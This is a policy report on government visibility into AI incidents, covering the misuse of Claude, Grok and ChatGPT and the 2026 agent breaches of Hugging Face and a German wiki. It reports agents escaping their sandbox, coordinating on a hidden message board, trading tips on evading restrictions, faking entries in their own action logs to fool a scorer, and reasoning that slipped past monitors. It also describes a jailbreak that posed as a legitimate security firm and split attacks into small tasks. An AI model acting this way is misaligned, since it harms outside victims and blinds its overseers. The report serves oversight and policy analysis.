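An institute therefore cannot rely on a model's answers about what it considers acceptable. Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either, because Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified. Companies that use such monitors on released agents could miss this behaviour too.

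The method may also become less useful with newer models. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers suspected this was partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment.

### Matching access to risk

UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could see the full records of the incident. A larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Developers and evaluators often settle the terms of such access case by case. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, proposed a common approach in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026).

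Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, not government regulators, but a thief would want an institute's copy of a model just as much. The framework rates how much each type of access could contribute to each security risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access would make it noticeably easier, and "low" means the access would help only indirectly. The table shows some of the ratings.

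| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Getting round safeguards | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Medium | High | Not rated | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the developer's test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

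Even asking a model ordinary questions carries some risk, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a copy. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues expect them to change as evidence accumulates.

A developer can use the ratings to set its conditions. For an evaluator who needs to read the weights, it might provide a secure computing environment that blocks copying, check the evaluator's security first, and screen the staff involved. Passwords would expire automatically when the project ends. The contract could require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards and to report any dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours.

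Some of these conditions would hinder monitoring. An institute that loses access when a project ends cannot repeat its test after an update, and one that has destroyed its records may be unable to compare an old result with a new incident. The framework also recommends logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to catch theft, but the Commission can have a developer turn off its logging during the Commission's tests. An institute could keep its own logs, but the developer would then have to trust the institute to detect any theft.

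The framework mainly covers human mistakes and people who steal or misuse access. It mentions models that misbehave on their own but largely sets them aside. Its controls would therefore have done little to prevent what happened at UK AISI two months later, when the people running the test were authorised to use the models but the agents went beyond their task.

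## How have governments learned of misuse and harm from released models?

In the best-documented cases, governments have learned of misuse from developers, journalists and the public. As far as public accounts show, no AI institute was the first to notice any of the five cases below, and only Canada's institute worked on one afterwards. None of the accounts mentions a compulsory incident report.

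### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded.

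The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing defences. They split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then searched the targets' systems for valuable databases, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, and collected passwords and private data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

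Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and "coordinated with authorities", which it did not name. At least one government therefore probably knew within days, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic contacted the police, an intelligence agency or CAISI. Some officials may also have learned of the campaign because their own agencies were targeted. The public found out on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic first noticed the campaign.

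California's reporting law would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone, because it had not yet taken effect and stolen data alone would not meet its threshold.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to generate millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a Canadian policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. That month, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

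Many of the images appeared publicly on the social network X, so officials could learn of the problem without xAI's records. They would still need those records to find out how many people had made such images, whether any filters had flagged the requests, and when staff realised what was happening.

The Commission could use its platform law because Grok was part of a large social network. It could not yet use the AI Office's powers over models, which did not begin until August. If people had made the same images with a separate app and shared them in private groups, the victims might have suffered just as much, but the Commission would probably have found out later and had less power to respond.

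### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that they had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had urged the company's leaders to notify the police, according to Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*.

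On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI told the police about the account only after the attack. When her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, even though it had a system for catching returning banned users. It gave the police that account too.

Ministers stepped in after the newspaper revealed what OpenAI had known. The Logic reported that Solomon summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa and found its protocols lacking. The police had heard from OpenAI itself, about eight months after it banned the account, but ministers may have learned of the earlier decision from the press.

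OpenAI promised Solomon a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users and repeat offenders, and he planned to ask Canada's AI Safety Institute to examine it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April he said that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing its own report, according to Narcity. Bélisle-Pipon (2026) objected in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that the company was offering internal changes in place of government oversight.

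An institute can use protocols to judge whether a company's rules are sensible, but not to learn what a particular user asked or how the model replied. In September an American journalist published some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the conversations indicated ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its safeguards. The federal government's statement that the report raised "serious questions" suggests that some of this was new to ministers seven months after the shooting.

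### Virus research and fake dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that began in May, when a classifier blocked someone from using Claude to write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain. The research involved altering the virus's ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military institute.

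The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, used a zero-retention service to hide the content, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic also shared its findings with other AI companies and unnamed government authorities.

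Nobody had been harmed, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report the case under the EU's rules or the American state laws. Its warning did not keep the platform offline, but it may have alerted officials to research they did not know about.

In another case, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic banned the accounts and sent details to other AI companies and to Apple and Google. Its account of the case does not mention the police or a consumer protection agency, although Anthropic wrote that it generally shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

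### The five cases compared

| Case | Who noticed first | What the developer knew | How a government learned | AI institute's known role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Anthropic | Suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and its extent about ten days later | From Anthropic, probably within days; office not named | None |
| Grok images | Probably users and the people pictured | Not public | Probably from the public images; the European Commission opened a case in January 2026 | None |
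| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI | Signs of possible violence in June 2025; second account found after the shooting | Police heard from OpenAI after the shooting; ministers acted after a newspaper report | Canada's institute examined OpenAI's protocols afterwards |
| Virus research | Anthropic | Blocked request in May 2026, then the platform behind it | From Anthropic in May 2026; office not named | None |
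| Dating apps | Anthropic | Fake personas in April 2026 | Unknown | None |

The developer noticed first in every case except Grok, because the early evidence was in private conversations that institutes cannot read. The developer therefore decided whether and when to tell a government. Anthropic apparently did so within days of discovering the espionage campaign, while OpenAI contacted the police about the Tumbler Ridge account only after people had died.

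These five cases cannot show how often developers tell governments about misuse, because they are known only through a developer or journalist publicising them or through harm that was visible to everyone. The table omits misuse that developers noticed but did not disclose, and misuse that nobody noticed. Three of the five cases come from Anthropic, perhaps only because it publishes more than its competitors. The last column is also uncertain, since a confidential tip to CAISI or UK AISI might never become public.

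### Developers' threat reports as a source

Developers' threat reports give governments some information from conversations officials could not otherwise see. Anthropic's September report covered seven kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. For some cases, the company published web domains and network addresses the offenders had used, which government cyber-defence staff could search for in their own systems.

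Some of the findings would also interest an intelligence agency. Anthropic discovered that the Chinese developer Moonshot had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of one person's movements with what he or she thought was Moonshot's model. Anthropic argued that AI companies will continue to gain information about such threats that governments lack.

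A government that relied on these reports would get selective information, often late. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases instead of typical ones. It published the chikungunya case four months after the investigation, without naming the country or the research institutions. It also has a commercial interest in some of its findings, since in several of them it accuses Chinese competitors of copying Claude. The evidence may well be sound, but outsiders cannot check it against the logs.

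Other reports cover much less. OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation, which used sham journalists and a sham think tank.

Studies of many accounts are more useful for finding patterns. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and matched the users' behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. An institute could use these results to decide which hacking skills to test in new models, although the analysis covers only the people Anthropic caught.

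Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a government that read only the case studies of alarming projects might wrongly assume that all such research was dangerous.

### A study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs of monitoring and reporting in a much larger set of cases. The researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to oversight after release. They removed cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480.

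A program searched the text and data on each incident for evidence that a company had met nine provisions. For example, it counted words about a recall or shutdown as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system. The provisions came from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk products, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary American guidelines.

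| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring described in the AI Act | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report under the AI Act | 82.9% of those the rule would cover |
| Evidence of a recall, suspension or removal | 57.5% |
| The company's own monitoring found the problem | 5.0% |

Companies had found only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Companies showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5 per cent of those incidents, compared with 5.3 per cent of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues consider internal monitoring the most promising place for companies to start, but warn that companies with good monitoring may also be better run in other ways.

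This comparison is weaker than it looks because the program used how each incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring. A company that found its own problem was therefore automatically more likely to count as compliant.

It is also misleading to describe the companies as breaking the AI Act, because its main rules for high-risk products do not apply yet.

The biggest difficulty is that press reports rarely describe a company's internal monitoring or its confidential letters to regulators. A company could have told a regulator about an incident on the same day and still be among the 82.9 per cent. Problems that companies find and fix quietly may never appear in the database, which makes outside detection look more common than it is. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and leave it to future research to check the program's results against experts' judgements.

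The study is therefore good evidence that the public rarely sees signs of monitoring or reporting, but it is a poor measure of how often companies do either. It did not test Article 55, the AI Act's reporting rule for developers of systemic-risk models. It also excluded deliberate misuse, so it would have left out most of the five cases above.

### When should a developer report a user?

A developer that finds espionage can often give a cyber agency the attackers' network addresses and warn their targets. Deciding whether to report a user is harder when the user seems likely to hurt someone but may not have committed a crime.

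Suppose a developer's reviewers find 1,000 worrying accounts in a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. If the developer refers every account to the police, they will look into 990 people who were never going to attack anyone. If it refers only the 100 most worrying accounts, and these include six of the attackers, the police will look into 94 harmless people and not hear about the other four attackers. The real numbers may be very different, but a developer faces the same trade-off wherever it sets the threshold.

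The public-safety argument for reporting users to the police is that a developer may be the only one to have received a warning. Banning an account doesn't stop its owner from attacking anyone, and the owner may open another. The police can check for things the developer can't see, such as access to guns or earlier threats. A strict threshold for reporting can miss real danger, because people don't necessarily tell a chatbot whom, how or when they plan to attack. O'Leary accepted this point in her letter. OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, and under the new ones it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to the police.

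Supporters of a legal duty can also argue that a company should not make such decisions alone, especially when its own staff disagree. A voluntary policy can change with the company's leaders or priorities, and a less careful competitor may have no policy. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

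The privacy objection is that companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a very large scale. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy thinks this would be hard to reconcile with the rights in Canada's Charter. People use chatbots to write violent fiction, vent their anger and describe thoughts they would never act on. OpenAI said it did not report the Tumbler Ridge account because "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police arrived unannounced at their door. Such a visit could frighten or even endanger someone in a mental health crisis.

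A legal duty to report could make this worse, since a company that risks punishment for staying silent has good reason to report every doubtful case. People in distress might then stop asking for help, or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Governments could also extend the duty to political speech, as China has. The Centre also objects that companies report to the police only when harm is already close, while safer design and better risk assessment could stop some cases from getting that far.

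The case for telling the police is strongest when trained reviewers find a credible risk of serious violence, even if the user has not named a place or date. OpenAI's revised criteria come close to this standard. The privacy objection is much stronger against automatic referrals or a duty to report every flagged conversation. The chikungunya case calls for a different approach because Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. A government biosecurity specialist could judge whether the research was dangerous better than a local police officer could.

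An AI institute could learn more from data on police referrals than from users' names, which it does not need for most of its work. If it knew how many accounts a developer's reviewers considered referring, how many they referred, and why they did not refer the rest, it could notice if the developer almost never contacted the police, or if referrals suddenly doubled after a change in the rules.

On 10 June, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would give a regulator some of this oversight. Chatbot companies would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting people in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. A new Digital Safety Commission, separate from the AI Safety Institute, could audit, inspect and penalize companies. British Columbia's attorney general,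 Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

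## Did reporting work when AI agents attacked outside organisations in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered or took over other organisations' computer systems while doing internal work for their developers, including tests of hacking ability. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in the worst attack.

These incidents still test the reporting rules. Outsiders suffered the consequences, and a model that OpenAI had already released took part in one attack. Most of the evidence was in the developers' private records, as it is when a customer misuses a model, so governments could learn who was responsible only if the developer noticed, understood what it was seeing and told someone.

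The reporting rules added little at first. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the worst attack. The European Commission received a formal report about a different incident but would not say when. In early December, it was still deciding whether to open investigations.

### Eight weeks from the first sign to the announcement

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to cheat in a hacking test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

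| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test, which they decided not to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found signs of a takeover of an internal software service and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
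| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI led staff back to the hacking tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's staff therefore had three warnings before the breach. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says that after the outage, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that the agents had built themselves a message board, or how much that mattered.

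This complicates any reporting law, because the deadline usually starts when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. In a large company, one team can know something for weeks before it reaches the people who deal with regulators. Moreover, in late May staff knew that agents were misbehaving in training and tests but did not know of any attack on an outside organisation.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It reported the breach to law enforcement before announcing it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and The Decoder reported that it had contacted the FBI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones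 it had replaced after the attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

OpenAI has since expanded a system that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, and estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to build a system that would have caught a failure after studying that failure. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is sceptical of such monitoring in general, because spotting bad behaviour in one agent's record is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions of records.

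### The German wiki and Anthropic's three companies

Other OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. They used it to exchange tips on cheating at tasks and getting round OpenAI's restrictions. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed the posts and started deleting them on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

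Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If it did so because of the wiki, somebody at the company knew about the problem two and a half months before the public did. But the agents' work might have finished that day.

The public learned of the takeover on 4 September from outside researchers, who had found it in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. It also cites four people who said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to investigate such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said the wiki takeover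 was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing similar events within weeks. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that none of the monitoring in place had caught the agents. This is hard to reconcile with Reuters' account that OpenAI found out before seeing the researchers' findings. OpenAI probably noticed too late to stop the agents early, and then did not tell the public.

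Anthropic announced its own incident on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 31 July, Commission officials said that both developers had told them about the incidents privately before going public. The Commission can't have had much advance notice about Hugging Face, because OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection.

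| Incident | First public account | Developer's public confirmation | What the Commission received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July | Private briefing before OpenAI's announcement |
| DseWiki | Outside researchers, 4 September | 5 September | Formal report, date undisclosed |
| Three companies | Anthropic, 30 July | 30 July | Private briefing before Anthropic's announcement |

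### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face breach?

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena applied these definitions to the breach within days of OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report it.

The first kind concerns a model's weights and requires a death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach. The second requires a catastrophe, and the breach was far less serious than that.

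The third is loss of control, which counts under the law only if it kills or injures someone. Most people would still call the events of July a loss of control, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet and hundreds of them spent days attacking another company.

That leaves deception, which requires no injury. It counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

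When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues have since found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent had records with some faked entries. The fakes they found were small trials. The agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and showed no sign of trying to fool people. But OpenAI was running the test and relied on those records, so the first condition looks easier to meet than it did in July.

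The second condition is less of an obstacle than some press coverage suggested, because the law excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena point out that this evaluation measured hacking ability in a closed environment, and that nobody seems to have planned for an attack on a real company.

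They consider the third condition the hardest to satisfy. More capable agents could do more damage, but that is true of most improvements in AI, and a breach with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. Someone could reply that the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyber-attacks without meaningful human oversight, and that 700 agents had just carried one out together. But OpenAI would still have had to decide that the breach made a disaster of that size materially more likely, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did.

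On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a State Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow's conclusion was defensible, but he reached it 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of faked records.

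The deception test is badly suited to a reporting law, because evidence needed to judge deception can come out after the reporting deadline. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ended on 4 August. The evidence that best helps an outsider decide whether the agents were deceptive came out three weeks later. The laws in New York and Illinois would not have helped even if they had been in force, because they use the same four categories and give the developer less time.

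### Did the EU's AI Act cover it?

The main European dispute is about the AI Act's exemption for research on models before they reach the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the EU should update the law to cover the risks of technology still being tested.

Küsters thinks the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because of this exemption. That view has some support, since Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that only a small number of OpenAI's staff used. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also raises doubt about whether the rules cover the breach.

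But about 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, two days before the breach. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol was available in Europe. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied rows from private datasets. Herbosch argues that the incident was reportable.

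OpenAI could answer that its tests were research, even though Sol was on sale, because they used the model without the filters and with fewer of the safeguards that customers get. I doubt a court would find either position absurd. Whoever is right about the exemption, the Commission would still have to show that the breach was a serious incident. Nobody died and no hospital or power station stopped working. The strongest grounds are serious harm to property and a breach of data protection rules, and both depend on what the agents took.

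The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days ran from 20 July, a report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI had briefed the Commission by then, though a briefing need not include everything the Code requires in a report.

These cases could also come under the Act's requirement that developers of systemic-risk models assess and reduce the risks from those models, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this argument, the Commission could ask whether a company that sells Sol had properly considered what Sol might do in an imperfectly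 isolated test with no filters, without having to prove that anyone missed a reporting deadline.

Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far, since its exemption for research doesn't depend on the research going well. The argument that the Act applies is most convincing for a model that is already on sale. For a model that never leaves the company, the Commission would have to explain why the exemption doesn't cover careless research. The next attack might involve only models that have never left the company.

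### What the Commission did

The Commission first talked with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers, one of its officials said the two companies would send more information and the Commission would then consider a formal follow-up.

On 7 September, three days after the news about DseWiki, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the takeover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). This is the first formal serious-incident report under the AI Act that the Commission is publicly known to have confirmed. It may not be the first notification, because Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web* links to an earlier story about OpenAI notifying the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act.

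Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the DseWiki report had arrived. If OpenAI filed in August, the Commission knew about the agents before the public did, and the reporting duty achieved something that voluntary disclosure had not. If it filed on 5 or 6 September, the Commission could have learned the main facts from the press first. If OpenAI's officials learned of the takeover on 10 August and filed on 6 September, they would have taken 27 days, longer than any of the Code's deadlines for a first report.

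It is also unclear which rule OpenAI was following. As TNW noted, nobody has shown that the takeover did measurable harm, and disruption on a dormant website is hard to fit into the Act's list of serious outcomes. OpenAI may have filed because its lawyers read the rules broadly, or because it thought staying silent would look worse after its troubles that summer.

OpenAI did not file a report every time. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the company had sent no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with OpenAI. Officials can evidently learn of an incident without a report, but they then lack the developer's formal account of the cause and remedy.

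By October the Commission had moved to formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name any of them.

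She said the requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. An accident in a laboratory therefore helped prompt a regulator to ask about monitoring after release, which no American agency is known to have done with the same legal force.

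On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, according to Stanciuc, the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### What OpenAI volunteered about Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report is far more informative than SB 53 would have required. The California law requires the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies for reporting and a short statement describing it. OpenAI published more than 30 pages, including a chronology timed to the minute and the warnings its own staff had missed, which a company worried only about its image would have left out.

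OpenAI also gave outside assessors access. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They took no payment for the assessment and thought it set an excellent precedent.

However, OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. The inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first sighting in May and the 19 July alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened. It was limited to seven questions, nearly all about how the agents had behaved. The investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failure went, or how well the company had investigated and planned its repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published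 version, though the investigators said that, apart from removals noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

There is therefore a detailed account of the agents but almost no independent account of the company. Readers can learn how one agent recruited others for risky experiments, but not why the staff on call on 27 June thought the test could continue. Knowing the staff's reasoning would be at least as useful to a government, because it could indicate how the same people would respond to a warning about a released model.

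The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to do most of the reading, because nobody could read that much material in six days. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model that had done most of the damage.

OpenAI was most open about the Hugging Face breach, which it had the least chance of hiding. Hugging Face had announced the breach, called in the police and was examining its own records, which contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers. At DseWiki, there was only a volunteer moderator deleting what looked like spam, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about that incident until the researchers did. Two cases from one company are weak evidence that developers disclose less when an incident is easier to hide, and Anthropic's announcement may be evidence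 against it. But it would be unwise to assume that developers will be as open about incidents that no outsider has noticed.

Other developers' silence is weak evidence that they had no such incidents. In July, KQED listed Meta among the companies that had not revealed any. By September, Mission Local had reported that Meta had disclosed one.

### What compulsion added

In Europe, officials judged the documents that companies had supplied voluntarily to be inadequate, and had the legal power to demand better ones. The AI Office's questions about security and monitoring also cover subjects that OpenAI had not let METR and Redwood Research examine. The answers are confidential, so the public has learned much less than the Commission.

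The duty to report did not make anyone notice the attacks sooner, and there is no evidence that it sped up disclosure, although it may have had some influence in private. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in July, days before it was due to gain the power to fine them. The briefings were formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to cooperate with a regulator they expect to deal with again soon.

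American officials had less information. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face but didn't name them, so it is unclear whether they included CAISI. Mission Local reported that members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records and got little. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this showed the need for mandatory rules. The contrast is suggestive, but the two requests were not equivalent, because the Commission can compel a company to reply and individual members of Congress can't.

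States used older legal powers to investigate. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the breach that the state's AI law had not covered. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and a few weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Such investigations can obtain internal messages and the names of decision-makers, which no incident form requires. But they start only after the damage is public and may take years.

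Neither route has dealt with the incidents that no developer has claimed. After the DseWiki story, the researchers added ten more websites to their report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a group of volunteers has now traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote but usually cannot tell which company was running them. The AI Office could ask every developer of a systemic-risk model whether the agents were its own, but a developer whose agents were all unreleased might reply that the Act does not oblige it to answer.

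## What would let governments see more, and at what cost?

Lawmakers, researchers and OpenAI have proposed ways to give governments more information than existing reporting rules provide, and sooner. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity offer some evidence about which proposals would work.

### Reporting systems with a record

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

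The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has let pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses confidentially since 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before passing anything on, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can normally avoid a penalty. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year.

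Keeping reports away from the people who hand out punishments would probably help with AI too. Anonymity would be much harder to copy, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an unusual failure might identify the company. Pilots also tend to know when they have nearly hit something, whereas OpenAI's staff misjudged several early signs in 2026.

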